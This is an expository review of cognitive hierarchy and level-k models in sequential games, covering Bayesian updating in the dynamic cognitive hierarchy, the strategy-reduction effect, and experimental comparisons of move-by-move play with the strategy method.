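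3. A level-2 player knows how levels 0 and 1 would play. At each information set she works out how likely each of them was to make the moves she has seen, revises her belief, and chooses the best way to continue.
4. Each higher level does the same with all the levels below it. A player who is indifferent between several moves picks one at random.

With one opponent whose moves everyone can see, the revised belief has a simple form. Let π_h(m) be the probability that a level-h opponent makes all the moves m that he has made so far. Then

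$$g_k(h \mid m) = \frac{g_k(h)\,\pi_h(m)}{\sum_{j<k} g_k(j)\,\pi_j(m)}.$$

In the standard level-k model, this fraction was zero over zero when the level-5 player 2 saw an unexpected pass. Here the denominator is always positive because every player above level 0 thinks she may be facing a level-0 opponent, who might make any move. No move is off-path, so Bayes' rule always gives an answer.

Because a player gives every information set some chance of being reached and updates by Bayes' rule, a plan that is best before the game is still best during it. She can foresee how her own belief and her opponent's belief about her will change, and she takes both into account in her first move.

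### One pass in the centipede game

In the four-node centipede game with an average level of 1.5, a level-2 player 1 starts out thinking that player 2 is at level 0 with probability 40 percent and at level 1 with probability 60 percent. Suppose that she passes at node 1 and he passes at node 2. A level-0 player 2 would have done this half the time, and a level-1 player 2 would have done it for certain. Her new belief that he is at level 0 is

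$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 1} = 0.25,$$

and she puts the other 75 percent on level 1.

The update changes her choice at node 3 from passing to stopping. Stopping gives her 2.5, while passing gives her 4 if he passes again and 2.25 if he stops, so passing is better only if the probability that he passes again is above 1/7, or about 14 percent. Only a level-0 player would pass again, and only half the time, so she now puts that probability at 12.5 percent. With her original belief she would have put it at 20 percent.

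She can work this out at node 1. Passing there and stopping at node 3 is worth 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.15, compared with 2.125 for never stopping and 1 for stopping immediately.

Every higher-level player 1 does the same. Player 2 passes at node 2 and stops at node 4 at every level above 0. Take the level-5 player 2 who caused the trouble in the standard model. After player 1 passes at node 1, he thinks that she will pass again with probability 45 percent. Passing is therefore worth about 2.29 to him, and stopping is worth 1.75. His estimate is also nearly right, since the true figure in this population is 44 percent. (Under strong level-k he would be certain that she was about to stop.)

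So with an average level of 1.5, players don't follow backward induction in this game, however high their own level. The average has to exceed about 3.2 before even a high-level player 2 stops at node 2, and about 6.1 before even a high-level player 1 stops at node 1. Even at 3.7, the estimate for game theorists playing the guessing game, player 2 would stop at node 2 only from level 6 up.

### Two outside options

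In version I of the battle of the sexes with an outside option, a level-1 player 1 stays out for a sure 3. A level-2 player 2 initially believes there is a 60 percent chance that player 1 is at level 1. If he sees her enter, Bayes' rule reduces that probability to zero, so he concludes that she is at level 0. A level-0 player 1 is equally likely to choose B or S after entering, so player 2 chooses S.

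Only a level-0 player 2 chooses B, and he does so half the time, so entering is never worth more than 2.5 to player 1. She stays out at every level, whatever the mix of levels. Strong level-k makes the same prediction.

Both models therefore underpredict how often player 2s chose B in the experiment by Evdokimov and Rustichini, where 78 percent did. DCH with an average level of 1.5 predicts about 11 percent. Even if every player were level 0, only 50 percent would choose B.

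The two models can differ in version II, where Out pays 2 and a level-1 player 1 enters and chooses B. A player 2 who sees her enter now has two explanations, level 0 and level 1. With the Poisson distribution and an average level of τ, a level-2 player 2 expects B with probability

$$\frac{0.25 + \tau}{0.5 + \tau}.$$

He chooses B too only if this probability exceeds 5/6, which requires τ above 1. With τ = 1.5 it is 87.5 percent, so he chooses B. A level-3 player 1 expects this reply often enough to enter, and from level 3 up the predictions match those of strong level-k.

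If τ is between 0.25 and 1, however, player 2 chooses S at every level above 0 and player 1 stays out from level 2 up. Entry still makes player 2 think it more likely that she is planning B, but he believes too many entrants choose at random for B to be his better choice. A strong level-k player 2 would ignore those random entrants, because he considers only the highest level consistent with entry.

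Schipper and Zhou expected DCH to have less forward-induction power than their own model, because DCH players do not attribute to an opponent the most sophisticated reasoning that fits the opponent's earlier moves. They do not consider this a defect, since testing both models on the same data could show how common forward induction is. The comparison will work only if the experimenter has a good estimate of τ, because the switch at τ = 1 lies just inside the usual range of estimates.

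### How beliefs about levels change

Lin and Palfrey prove that in games where every player sees every move, a player's beliefs about different opponents stay independent of one another. When one opponent moves, she learns only about that opponent. The proof assumes that the players' levels are independent to begin with.

The result can fail when moves are hidden. In one of their examples, players 1 and 2 each choose left or right, with player 2 seeing player 1's choice. If they choose differently, player 3 has to move without knowing which of them went left. Both would go right at level 1, so a level-2 player 3 knows that they cannot both be at level 1. When the average level is 1.5, he gives each of them a 37.5 percent chance of being at level 1. If his beliefs were independent, he would give a 14 percent chance that both are, but the true chance is zero.

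The other result is that the set of levels a player considers possible can only shrink, though it always includes level 0. Once a move has ruled out a level, no later move can bring it back, because Bayes' rule keeps a zero probability at zero. This holds even if some moves are hidden or the levels are not independent.

The result concerns which levels remain possible and does not imply that opponents look more sophisticated as the game goes on. In the centipede game, a pass lowered the probability of level 0 from 40 to 25 percent. A move that low levels would choose, or that only a few of the higher levels would choose, can raise that probability.

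### Sophisticated players who ignore backward induction

One might expect players at very high levels to end up at the backward-induction solution, since they know almost the true distribution of levels and use everything they see. Lin and Palfrey constructed two small trees to show that they need not. In the first, player 1 begins by going left or right. (Player 1's payoff comes first.)

- **Left:** player 2 can end the game with payoffs (3, 4), or let player 1 choose between (1, 6) and (4, 3).
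- **Right:** player 2 can end the game with (2, 5), or let player 1 choose between ending it with (6, 1) and handing the move back to player 2, who then picks (10, 2) or (3, 3).

Backward induction has player 1 go left and player 2 end the game with (3, 4). When the average level is 1.5, both players do this if they are at level 3 or higher. A level-3 player 2 who sees player 1 go left rules out level 1, because a level-1 player 1 would go right. He raises his probability that she is at level 2 from 31 to 69 percent, and that she is at level 0 from 28 to 31 percent. His expected payoff from continuing is then about 3.46, so he ends the game and gets 4.

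On the right-hand side, suppose that player 2 lets the game continue. He has given up 5 for at most 3, which no player above level 0 would do, so player 1 concludes at every level that he is choosing at random. She hands the move back to him, since an even chance of 10 or 3 is worth 6.5, more than the 6 she could take. By backward induction she should take the 6, since player 2 would otherwise choose (3, 3).

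The second tree is the same except that player 1 gets 1.5 instead of 4 in the outcome (4, 3). This does not affect the backward-induction solution, but it makes going left less attractive against players who do not follow it. A level-1 player 1 goes right. A player 2 who sees player 1 go left concludes that she is at level 0 and lets her choose again, hoping for the 6. This makes going left a bad choice for higher levels of player 1, so they all go right too. The backward-induction outcome can occur only if both players are at level 0, and its overall probability is f(0)²/4, or about 1.2 percent when the average level is 1.5.

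That outcome disappears as level-0 players become rarer. Lin and Palfrey (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Extensive Form Games*, an earlier version of the same work, note that the most sophisticated players can violate backward or forward induction even when the average level grows without limit. Version I of the outside-option game shows this for forward induction. Only level-0 players enter, however rare they are, and no reasoning player follows the forward-induction argument for entering.

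Play that requires an obviously bad move does vanish as the average level rises. Lin and Palfrey call a move strictly dominated if its best possible outcome is worse than the worst outcome of some alternative, like giving up 5 for at most 3. Only level-0 players make such moves, so a course of play that needs one has a probability of at most f(0)/n when the player has n moves to choose from. With two moves, this bound is 11 percent for an average level of 1.5 and 2.5 percent for an average of 3. In the first tree, player 1's odd choice on the right-hand side hardly matters in a sophisticated population, because she will almost never have to make it. In the second tree, however, the players depart from backward induction on the path they actually follow.

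More reasoning does not always bring a player closer to equilibrium either. In the simultaneous-move version of the model, if a player at one level makes her equilibrium choice, all higher levels in the same role make it too. This can fail in the sequential version. Lin and Palfrey change the second tree again, raising player 1's payoff from 3 to 8 when player 2 ends the game on the left. With an average level of 1.5, player 1 goes left at level 1, which is the equilibrium move. At level 2 she goes right, because she expects too many level-1 opponents, who would let the game continue and leave her with 1.5. At level 3 she goes left again, because she also expects level-2 opponents, who would end the game there.

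### A store that passes for level 0

In DCH a player can also gain by making her opponents underestimate her. Lin and Palfrey show this with the chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1978. A chain store faces possible competitors one at a time. Each sees all earlier play before deciding whether to enter the store's market. If a competitor enters, the store can fight or cooperate.

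| | Competitor | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 3 | 10 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | 0 | 0 |
| Competitor enters, store cooperates | 4 | 4 |

Backward induction implies that the store never fights. It would cooperate with the last competitor, so fighting the second-to-last cannot deter anyone, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Selten argued that a real store might well fight early competitors to deter later ones. Ho and Su reproduced this behavior by assuming that a level-0 store always fights, but DCH can produce it even if a level-0 store fights or cooperates with equal probability.

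Lin and Palfrey's example has 10 percent of players at level 0, 15 percent at level 1, 60 percent at level 2 and 15 percent at level 3. A level-1 competitor thinks the store will fight half the time, so she expects a payoff of 2 from entering and stays out. Stores at levels 1 and 2 always cooperate because they believe all competitors are at level 0 or 1, and competitors at those levels ignore the store's past actions.

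A level-2 competitor does pay attention to what the store has done. She starts out believing there is a 40 percent chance that the store is level 0, which is low enough for her to enter, and that chance falls each time she sees the store cooperate. If the store has ever fought, she is certain it is level 0 and stays out. Level-3 competitors reason the same way.

The level-3 store knows this. Suppose that a competitor has entered and only one more is still to come. Fighting lowers the store's payoff by 4 now, but the store gains 6 if the next competitor is at level 2, because she then stays out. The store believes she is at level 2 with probability 0.60/0.85, or about 71 percent. The expected gain is 4.24, which is more than 4, so the store fights. When the last competitor enters, it cooperates, because there are no more competitors to deter.

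After the first fight, the store can cooperate with everyone who enters and still keep its reputation, because competitors at levels 2 and 3 have ruled out every level except 0 and will still think it is choosing at random. A level-4 competitor, if there were any, would enter. With the same shares, she would believe after one fight on first entry that the store was at level 3 with probability 75 percent.

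The effect does not depend on the unusually large share of level-2 players that Lin and Palfrey chose. With Poisson shares and an average level of 1.5, the competitors at levels 1 and 2 behave in the same way. The level-3 store expects to gain about 1.86 for each competitor still to come, so it fights as long as at least three remain.

In the usual explanation of such deterrence, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson gave in 1982, competitors suspect that the store might have payoffs that make it prefer to fight. In DCH, everyone knows the payoffs, and the store instead manipulates competitors' beliefs about how well it reasons.

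### Branded by one mistake

The least plausible part of the model is how much the competitors infer from one move. Lin and Palfrey themselves describe the learning as "extreme", because after a single dominated move everyone permanently believes that the player is at level 0, even if he made the move by accident.

A small rate of mistakes would change some predictions. In the first tree above, player 1 handed the move back to player 2 because she was certain he was choosing at random. Suppose instead that players above level 0 make the wrong choice 3 percent of the time. A very sophisticated player 1 would then put the chance that player 2 is at level 0 at about 83 percent. Handing back the move would be worth about 5.93, less than the 6 she can take for certain, so she would follow backward induction.

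People who make one bad choice seem more likely to make another, but their choices are far from random. In Gonçalves and colleagues' experiment with boxes of money, even those who chose the worse box usually took the larger sum in it, whereas a level-0 player would do so only half the time.

Lin and Palfrey suggest letting players at every level make mistakes, with mistakes less likely the more they reduce the player's payoff, as in quantal response models. No move would then rule out any level, and beliefs would change more smoothly. They conjecture that very high-level players would approach backward induction when mistakes are rare enough. The change would add another parameter to estimate.

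A more basic worry is that so much depends on level-0 players, whose behavior the model doesn't explain. They keep Bayes' rule applicable only if some of them exist and they might take any action. If level-0 players in version I always stayed out, player 2 would again have no explanation for entry. Schipper and Zhou treat level-0 players as existing only in other players' minds, but DCH can't, because its players know the true relative shares of the lower levels. Estimates of the level-0 share vary a good deal.

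Lin and Palfrey defend having level-0 players choose at random, partly because this favors no move over another. Other researchers have used level-0 players who pick the most eye-catching option or avoid the one with the lowest possible payoff. These rules may be more realistic in a particular game, but they have the same drawback as Ho and Su's game-by-game rules. Even with random choice, the modeler must decide whether level-0 players randomize at each node or among reduced strategies.

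Schipper and Zhou also ask where players get their knowledge of the population. A DCH player is wrong about her own place in it but knows the exact proportions of the levels below her. They think this assumption suits settings where people have had a chance to learn what others are like, and that strong level-k may suit unfamiliar ones better. This would be awkward for DCH, because economists developed level-k models largely to explain how people play a game for the first time.

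### Levels without limited reasoning

*Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* (Liu 2024) shows that the cognitive hierarchy model and DCH do not require us to assume that a level-2 player stops after two steps because she cannot or will not take a third, though all the models so far can easily be read that way. The paper belongs to epistemic game theory, which studies what players must believe about one another for a particular solution to result.

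In Liu's version, every player is rational, and there is no limit on how far anyone can reason. Each player has a type with a number attached, and the types differ in their payoffs and beliefs:

- A type-0 player receives the same payoff whatever happens. Every choice is equally good for her, so she can choose at random and still be rational.
- A type-k player with k above 0 cares about the payoffs of the game. She believes that her opponent's type has a lower number than hers, with the same relative shares as in the cognitive hierarchy model.
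- If she thinks that her opponent may be type 0, she expects that type to choose every strategy with equal probability.

Every player believes that these descriptions are true and that all players are rational, believes that the others believe this too, and so on without end. Liu then eliminates the choices that are inconsistent with these beliefs, round by round, using a form of Δ-rationalizability.

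A type-k player's choices stop changing after at most k rounds of reasoning. A type-1 player expects to face only type 0, so one round settles her choices. A type-2 player expects to face types 0 and 1, whose choices are settled after one round, so hers are settled after two. The same argument applies to each higher type.

She may also need fewer rounds. In the two-player guessing game with a target of two thirds of the average, the lower number always wins. Every type above 0 can see this immediately and choose zero, so one round is enough for all of them.

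Liu proves that, except in games with exact ties, this procedure gives the same choices as the cognitive hierarchy model in two-player simultaneous games and as DCH in two-player sequential games where players see every move. Ties matter because a DCH player expects an indifferent opponent to choose each of his best moves with equal probability, while Liu's players may expect any mixture of them.

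For sequential games, Liu assumes that players keep believing in one another's rationality for as long as the observed moves allow. Strong level-k also uses this assumption, called the best-rationalization principle. In Liu's model, however, no move can contradict an opponent's rationality, because a type-0 player might rationally make any move. When player 2 gives up 5 for at most 3, player 1 concludes that he does not care about the payoffs, and she replies as she would if she thought he was not thinking.

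The same choices could therefore come from people who can reason only a step or two, or from people who can reason without limit but expect others to reason less. Liu concludes that observed behavior cannot distinguish these two populations. If most subjects in an experiment choose like levels 1 and 2, that alone does not show that they were unable to reason further.

The second reading also makes strong assumptions. Each player must be certain that her opponent is a lower type than she is, and everyone must take this pattern of beliefs for granted. For simultaneous games, Liu shows that the result is an equilibrium of a game in which the players disagree from the start about how the types are distributed. If player 1 is type 5 and player 2 is type 7, each best replies to what she expects of the other, although player 1 assigns zero probability to player 2's true type.

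Information about the opponent could help to show whether ability or low expectations limit a player's reasoning. A player who has reached the limit of her ability should not reason further after learning that she faces an expert, whereas a player held back only by low expectations of her opponent should. As evidence against backward level-k, Schipper and Zhou cite experiments in which choices depended on beliefs about the opponent. These experiments suggest that such beliefs explain at least some of what looks like limited reasoning.

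## Why do predictions change when the same game is written differently?

In every version of the hierarchy, a level-1 player replies to an opponent who chooses at random. If the opponent moves only once, he picks each option with equal probability. If he moves twice, the modeller can have him pick at random each time or pick one plan for the whole game at random, and the two kinds of random player behave differently. Battigalli uses two very small games to show that this difference can reverse a reasoning player's choice.

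### One good option in four, or one in three

In the two-move game, player 1 can end play at once, which gives both players 2, or go on. If she goes on, player 2 can quit, which gives both nothing, or continue. If he continues, he then chooses between *a*, which gives both 7, and *b*, which gives both nothing.

The one-move game merges player 2's two moves into one. If player 1 goes on, player 2 chooses once between quitting, continuing with *a*, and continuing with *b*. The payoffs are the same as before.

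A level-1 player 1 expects player 2 to choose at random. In the two-move game, she expects him to continue half the time and then pick *a* half the time. Her expected payoff from going on is ¼ × 7 = 1.75, so she takes the sure 2. In the one-move game, she expects a one-third chance that he picks the option that gives her 7. Her expected payoff from going on is then 7/3, or about 2.33, so she goes on.

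A player 2 at any level above 0 gives player 1 a payoff of 7 in both games, so player 1's choice differs only because a level-0 player 2, who chooses at random, behaves differently. In this pair of games, the predictions differ little above level 1. If the average level is 1.5, a level-2 player 1 in the two-move game expects 0.4 × 1.75 + 0.6 × 7 = 4.9 from going on. She would take the 2 only if level-0 players were more than twenty times as common as level-1 players.

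Lin and Palfrey, who discovered the effect and named it the **strategy-reduction effect**, give an example in which it reaches the top of the hierarchy. They use the last of the small trees in which player 1 starts by going left or right:

- **Left:** player 2 can end the game with payoffs (8, 4), or let player 1 choose between (1, 6) and (1.5, 3).
- **Right:** player 2 can end the game with (2, 5), or let player 1 choose between ending it with (6, 1) and handing the move back to player 2, who then picks (10, 2) or (3, 3).

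Player 2 has three nodes and therefore eight full strategies, but only six reduced ones, because his choice at the last node is irrelevant if he has already ended the game. A level-1 player 1 expects 4.75 from going left, whether player 2 chooses at random at each node or picks one of the six reduced strategies at random. Her expected payoff from going right depends on how likely he is to let her continue and then give her the 10. If he chooses at random at each node, that probability is 1/4, so she expects 4.25 from going right and goes left. If he picks a reduced strategy at random, it is 1/3, so she expects 5 and goes right.

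Player 1 goes left on the tree and right in the reduced table. With an average level of 1.5, two players at level 3 or above reach the backward-induction outcome (8, 4) on the tree. In the reduced table, player 1 goes right at every level above 0, whatever the distribution of levels, and player 2 then ends the game with payoffs (2, 5).

### Equal chances over what?

The cause is a matter of counting. Suppose a player has information sets with a₁, a₂, …, aₙ options. He then has a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ full strategies. If he chooses at random at each information set, the probability that he ends up following any particular full strategy is

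$$\frac{1}{a_1}\times\frac{1}{a_2}\times\dots\times\frac{1}{a_n},$$

which is one divided by the number of full strategies. Random choice at every node is therefore the same thing as random choice among full strategies.

A reduced strategy is a group of full strategies that always lead to the same play, and these groups can differ in size. The full strategies in a group agree at every information set that the reduced strategy allows play to reach and may differ at the others, so the size of the group is the product of the numbers of options at the information sets that the reduced strategy rules out. In the two-move game, quitting rules out player 2's second move, which has two options, so that group contains two full strategies. The other two groups contain one each. A player who chooses at random at each node quits with probability 2/4 and follows each of the other reduced strategies with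 probability 1/4.

Each reduced strategy bundles together full strategies that differ only in moves the player's own earlier choices rule out. Choosing at random among reduced strategies gives every bundle the same probability, whatever its size, so the largest bundles lose the most probability compared with choosing at random among full strategies. The largest bundles are plans that end a player's part in the game early, such as stopping at the first opportunity in the centipede game, because these plans rule out many later moves.

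### The tree and the full table agree

If random choice at each node matches random choice among full strategies, a cognitive hierarchy should give the same predictions on the tree and in the full normal form. Battigalli proves that it does. The proof works up from the bottom of the hierarchy:

1. Level-0 players behave identically on the tree and in the full table, by the counting argument.
2. Suppose that all levels below k behave identically. A level-k player then expects the same mixture of opponents in both, so each of her plans leads to every possible ending with the same probability in both.
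3. Her best plan is also the same. Because of the level-0 opponents, no node that her plan allows has probability zero, so the plan that is best before the game stays best during it.
4. Level k therefore behaves identically too, and the argument moves on to level k + 1.

The theorem assumes that an indifferent player chooses each of her best moves with equal probability. It also covers games with hidden moves, as long as players never forget what they knew or did. In the version published in 2026, Battigalli presents the theorem as qualifying and explaining the effect that Lin and Palfrey had observed.

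In the four-node centipede game, both calculations favor stopping at node 3 for a level-2 player 1. On the tree, once she has reached node 3, she expects 2.5 from stopping and about 2.47 from passing. When she compares whole plans in the full table, the gap is smaller (2.15 against 2.125) because she reaches node 3 only with probability 0.8.

The reduced table gives different predictions from the tree because it contains a different level-0 player. In their work on the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, Lin and Palfrey attribute much of the difference to learning, since a player on the tree becomes less inclined, as play continues, to think that her opponent is at level 0. But a player with the full table makes the same choices as a player on the tree without seeing any moves, because her planning already takes into account which kinds of opponent would pass.

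The equivalence between the tree and the full table depends on players choosing exact best replies. Lin and Palfrey note that if players make mistakes, as in quantal response models, the two will generally give different predictions.

### When merging is harmless

Reducing the table doesn't change the predictions if each player's bundles are all the same size, because equal chances over full strategies then give equal chances over reduced ones. Battigalli calls such games **equi-reducible**. The simplest examples are games, such as the one-move game, in which no player moves more than once in any course of play. Every bundle then contains a single full strategy, so the full and reduced tables are identical.

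Some games with several moves per player also qualify. In one of his examples, player 1 goes left or right and player 2 then moves. If she goes left, one of player 2's moves lets her choose among four actions. If she goes right, each of his two moves lets her choose between two actions. She therefore has 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 full strategies. Four distinct plans start with left, and each one's bundle contains 2 × 2 = 4 full strategies, which differ only in what she would do after right. Four more plans start with right, and each one's bundle also contains four full strategies, which differ only in what she would do after left. The eight plans therefore have probability 1/8 each, whichever way the modeller defines random choice.

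The condition can hold for one player and fail for another. In Lin and Palfrey's left-or-right tree, every reduced strategy of player 1 contains two full strategies, so reducing her side of the table changes nothing, and the change in predictions comes entirely from reducing player 2's side.

Game theorists also compare trees directly, by listing changes to a tree that seem not to matter strategically. Two are relevant here:

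- *Interchanging simultaneous moves.* If two players choose without seeing each other's choice, the tree still has to show one of them first. The modeller can swap the order.
- *Merging successive moves.* If a player moves twice in a row, the modeller can replace the two moves with one choice among the combinations, as in the step from the two-move game to the one-move game. The reverse operation splits one choice into two.

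Interchanging leaves every player with the same information sets and the same options at each, so the full table stays the same, and so do the cognitive hierarchy's predictions. Merging removes an information set and can change the relative sizes of the bundles, so it can change the predictions. According to Battigalli, earlier results by Giacomo Bonanno and others establish that two trees whose full strategies lead to the same courses of play can differ only by interchanging. If two trees agree only in their reduced strategies, they may also differ by merging or splitting.

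### Why standard level-k loses the equivalence

In the standard level-k model, a level-1 player faces the same random opponent as in the cognitive hierarchy, so the tree and the full table agree at level 1. Reducing the table also has the same effect as in the cognitive hierarchy. But from level 2 up, step 3 of the proof fails, because a player who is certain of her opponent's level may assign some nodes zero probability.

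In the two-move game, a level-1 player 1 takes the sure 2, so a level-2 player 2 is certain that he will never move. In the full table, all four of his strategies are therefore worth 2 to him. If he breaks the tie at random, he behaves like a level-0 player, so a level-3 player 1 expects only 1.75 from going on and takes the 2. A level-4 player 1 expects a level-3 player 2, who plans to continue and pick *a*, so she goes on. With random tie-breaking, player 1's choice in the table keeps alternating, with the sure 2 at odd levels and going on at even levels. Schipper and Zhou leave ties open, so in their version a level-3 player 1 may do either.

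In the extensive form, player 2's choice is easy. If player 1 unexpectedly goes on, then whatever the reason, continuing and picking *a* gives player 2 a payoff of 7 and everything else gives him nothing. In both backward and strong level-k, he does this at every level above 0, so player 1 goes on at every level from 2 up.

The one-move game does not have this problem even in normal form, because a level-1 player 1 goes on and player 2 is never surprised. So in standard level-k, merging two moves into one can change the odds of random play and also remove the unreached node where the normal form gives no prediction.

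### A level-2 player at node 3

The centipede game is the best place to measure the effect because experimenters compare the two ways of playing most often in this game. In the four-node game with an average level of 1.5, a level-1 player 1 never stops and a level-1 player 2 stops at node 4 in both forms. Above level 0, the two forms' predictions therefore first differ at level 2.

In the reduced table, a level-0 player 2 chooses each of his three plans with probability 1/3. A level-2 player 1 still puts 40 percent on level 0 and 60 percent on level 1, so her plans are worth

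- never stop: 0.4 × (0.75 + 2.25 + 4)/3 + 0.6 × 2.25 ≈ 2.28
- stop at node 3: 0.4 × (0.75 + 2.5 + 2.5)/3 + 0.6 × 2.5 ≈ 2.27
- stop at node 1: 1

She never stops. On the tree she stops at node 3.

Predictions change because two thirds of random opponents pass at node 2 in the reduced table, compared with half on the tree. The chance that player 2 would pass again at node 4 is therefore 15.4 percent in the table and 12.5 percent on the tree. Passing is worthwhile for player 1 only if this chance is above 1/7 (14.3 percent), so it is worthwhile in the table but not on the tree.

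At level 3, player 1 stops at node 3 in the table too, because she thinks that level-0 opponents are rarer. Player 2 stops at node 4 at every level above 0 in both forms. With levels distributed as in the Poisson formula, these choices produce the following endings:

| How the game ends | Tree | Reduced table |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at node 1 | 11% | 7% |
| Stop at node 2 | 10% | 7% |
| Stop at node 3 | 44% | 25% |
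| Stop at node 4 | 33% | 56% |
| Nobody stops | 2% | 5% |

About 65 percent of games end by node 3 on the tree, compared with 39 percent in the reduced table. Most of the gap comes from the quarter of player 1s who are at level 2.

A prediction this large deserves some caution because it depends on near-ties. In the table, a level-2 player 1 prefers never stopping by less than 0.02, and on the tree she prefers stopping by about 0.03. Small mistakes would make her behave almost the same way in both. The prediction also depends on the average level, because she chooses differently in the two forms only if that average is between 1.25 and 1.67. Outside that range, most of the difference comes from the level-0 players or from a smaller group at a higher level.

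### Why play should stop earlier on the tree

Lin and Palfrey prove that the direction of the effect in centipede games does not depend on these particular numbers. Their games have S moves for each player, and each pass adds c to both sums, with c between 1/3 and 1. (If c is above 1, passing everywhere is the equilibrium. If it is below 1/3, every player above level 0 stops immediately.)

They describe each player's behavior by a cutoff for each node, the lowest level that stops there. Every higher level in the same role stops there too. A cutoff may not exist, in which case every reasoning player passes. Their conditions for a cutoff to exist look different for the tree and the table, but both fit one formula. Consider a node at which the opponent has already passed up m chances to stop. Some level above 0 stops there if and only if

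$$\frac{f(0)\,w(m+1)+A}{f(0)\,w(m)+1-f(0)} < \frac{1-c}{1+c}.$$

Here f(0) is the share of level-0 players and w(m) is the fraction of them who pass at their first m chances. A is the share of players above level 0 who would pass at the opponent's next node. The left side is the probability that a very sophisticated player assigns to the opponent passing next, given all the opponents who could have come this far. The right side is the probability at which stopping and passing are equally good, which is 1/7 when c = 0.75.

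The two forms differ in w(m), the probability that a player passes m times in a row. In the extensive form, a player who tosses a coin at each move does so with probability (1/2)ᵐ. In the normal form, a player who picks one of the S + 1 reduced strategies at random does so with probability (S + 1 − m)/(S + 1), which falls much more slowly as m grows.

At player 1's last node, A is zero, because every player 2 above level 0 stops at the end. The condition then becomes an upper limit on the share of level-0 players:

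$$f(0) < \frac{N}{N+\frac{3c-1}{1-c}},\qquad N = 2^S \text{ on the tree},\quad N = S+1 \text{ in the reduced table}.$$

If random players are more common than this limit, no reasoning player 1 ever stops, because the chance of another pass is worth waiting for. The table gives the limit for c = 0.75. Its last two columns give the average level that a Poisson population needs to meet the limit.

| Moves for each player | Limit on level 0: tree | Limit on level 0: reduced table | Average level: tree | Average level: reduced table |
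|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 38% | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 62% | 44% | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 93% | 58% | 0.08 | 0.54 |

In the extensive form of a long game, an opponent who has passed five times is very unlikely to be choosing at random at each move, so even a population made up mostly of random players contains some who stop near the end. In the reduced normal form, random players choose plans to pass many times as often as any other plan, so five passes are much weaker evidence that an opponent is not random.

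The theorem is that the cutoff on the tree is never higher than the cutoff in the reduced table, at any node and for any distribution of levels. The proof starts at the last node, where the cutoff is level 1 in both forms. At player 1's last node, the tree has the looser limit because 2ˢ is larger than S + 1. The proof then moves back one node at a time. At each node, the tree favors stopping because more opponents will stop at the next node, by the previous step, and because the random opponents give less reason to pass. A centipede game should therefore end earlier when people play it move by move. Lin and Palfrey extend the result to games in which the pot multiplies with each pass, as in McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment.

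The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which shrinks as level-0 players become rarer. In the four-node game, for example, a high-level player 2 stops at node 2 only if the average level is above about 3.21 on the tree and about 3.23 in the reduced table. The direction is specific to these games. In Battigalli's pair, merging the moves makes player 1 more willing to rely on her opponent and leads her to the better outcome.

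### A defect, a modelling choice or a different game?

Hu and colleagues trace the idea behind the objection to a 1952 paper by F. B. Thompson, who called two games strategically equivalent if they share a reduced normal form. Kohlberg and Mertens later required that a solution not distinguish between such games. The cognitive hierarchy model violates this requirement even when the change to the game is trivial. Suppose that player 2 in the one-move game gets a second way to quit, which also leaves both players with nothing. This doesn't change the payoffs available to either player, but a level-1 player 1, who expects player 2 to choose at random, now sees a one-in-four chance of the good outcome instead of one in three, and takes the sure 2.

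Battigalli points out, however, that among established solution concepts, Nash equilibrium and the repeated elimination of weakly dominated strategies meet the requirement, while sequential equilibrium and strong rationalizability do not. Strong rationalizability and the cognitive hierarchy fail in opposite cases. Merging a player's successive moves does not change the predictions of strong rationalizability, but replacing the tree with its full table can.

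Another response is to treat the effect as the result of a careless choice of level 0. Battigalli proves that the reduced table gives the same predictions as the tree if each reduced strategy gets a probability proportional to the number of full strategies it bundles together, provided that no reasoning player is indifferent. In the reduced table of the two-move game, the random player 2 would then quit with probability 1/2 and choose each other plan with probability 1/4, and the prediction would be the same in both forms.

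This repair requires information that the reduced table doesn't contain. The reduced table of the two-move game is identical to the table of the one-move game apart from the labels, but the correct probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for the two-move game and 1/3 each for the one-move game. The modeller therefore has to know which tree the table came from.

A modeller can also remove the difference by assuming, as Kawagoe and Takizawa did, that a level-0 player picks a reduced strategy at random even when the game is played in extensive form.

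Lin and Palfrey use the argument that random choice favors no option over another. This argument does not help to choose between randomizing over moves at each node and randomizing over plans, because it applies only to a given list of options. It implies equal chances for each move at a node if the list contains moves, and equal chances for each plan if it contains plans.

Battigalli argues that taking turns, secretly committing to a full strategy and secretly committing to a reduced one are three different games, so he rejects the idea that the effect is merely a matter of presentation. In his view, we should assume that people will play these games the same way only if a theory implies it. If we like certain theories, he writes, we must "accept the equivalences they entail and no more".

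Treating this apparent flaw as a prediction that could be wrong seems the most defensible position. The modeller must then fix the level-0 rule before seeing the data, because a researcher who can decide afterwards whether level-0 players randomize at each node or over whole plans can fit either result. If level-0 players choose at random among whatever options the experimenter offers, people should stop later when they choose among reduced strategies than when they play the tree, and should behave the same way on the tree and with full strategies. The strategy method in its usual form would then be a misleading way to study sequential play, at least for researchers who analyze their data with a cognitive hierarchy.

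It is less clear what subjects imagine when an experimenter shows them a tree and asks them for a reduced strategy. They might picture an opponent who chooses at random each time he moves, or one who picks at random from the same short list of plans they see. Battigalli raises this question and thinks the centipede data analyzed by Lin and Palfrey favor the second possibility.

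## Do people play the tree and the table differently?

In centipede games, people stop a little later when they choose a plan in advance than when they play move by move. The gap between the two methods is much larger in a logic puzzle with hidden information. The cause is harder to establish because committing to a plan changes more than a subject's list of options. She also has to decide without seeing her opponent's moves, has less reason to get angry with him, and has to think through several situations at once.

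### Differences that random play cannot explain

Older experiments show that some of these other causes matter. Brandts and Charness surveyed 29 comparisons of direct response with the strategy method and found no difference in 16, mixed results in 9 and a clear difference in 4. Many of the games were ultimatum or trust games, in which one player makes an offer or a transfer and the other responds. The responder's strategy must include an answer to every possible offer or transfer, but she moves only once, so none of her strategies merge. A cognitive hierarchy model therefore predicts the same behavior under both methods, and any difference in these games must have another cause.

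The clearest difference is in punishment. In all five studies where Brandts and Charness could compare it, subjects punished or rejected more in live play than when they decided in advance. In one of them, by Jeannette Brosig and colleagues (2003), second movers could give up 2 German marks to cost a selfish first mover 14. This was done by 42 percent of those who had just seen the selfish move and by none of those who decided in advance.

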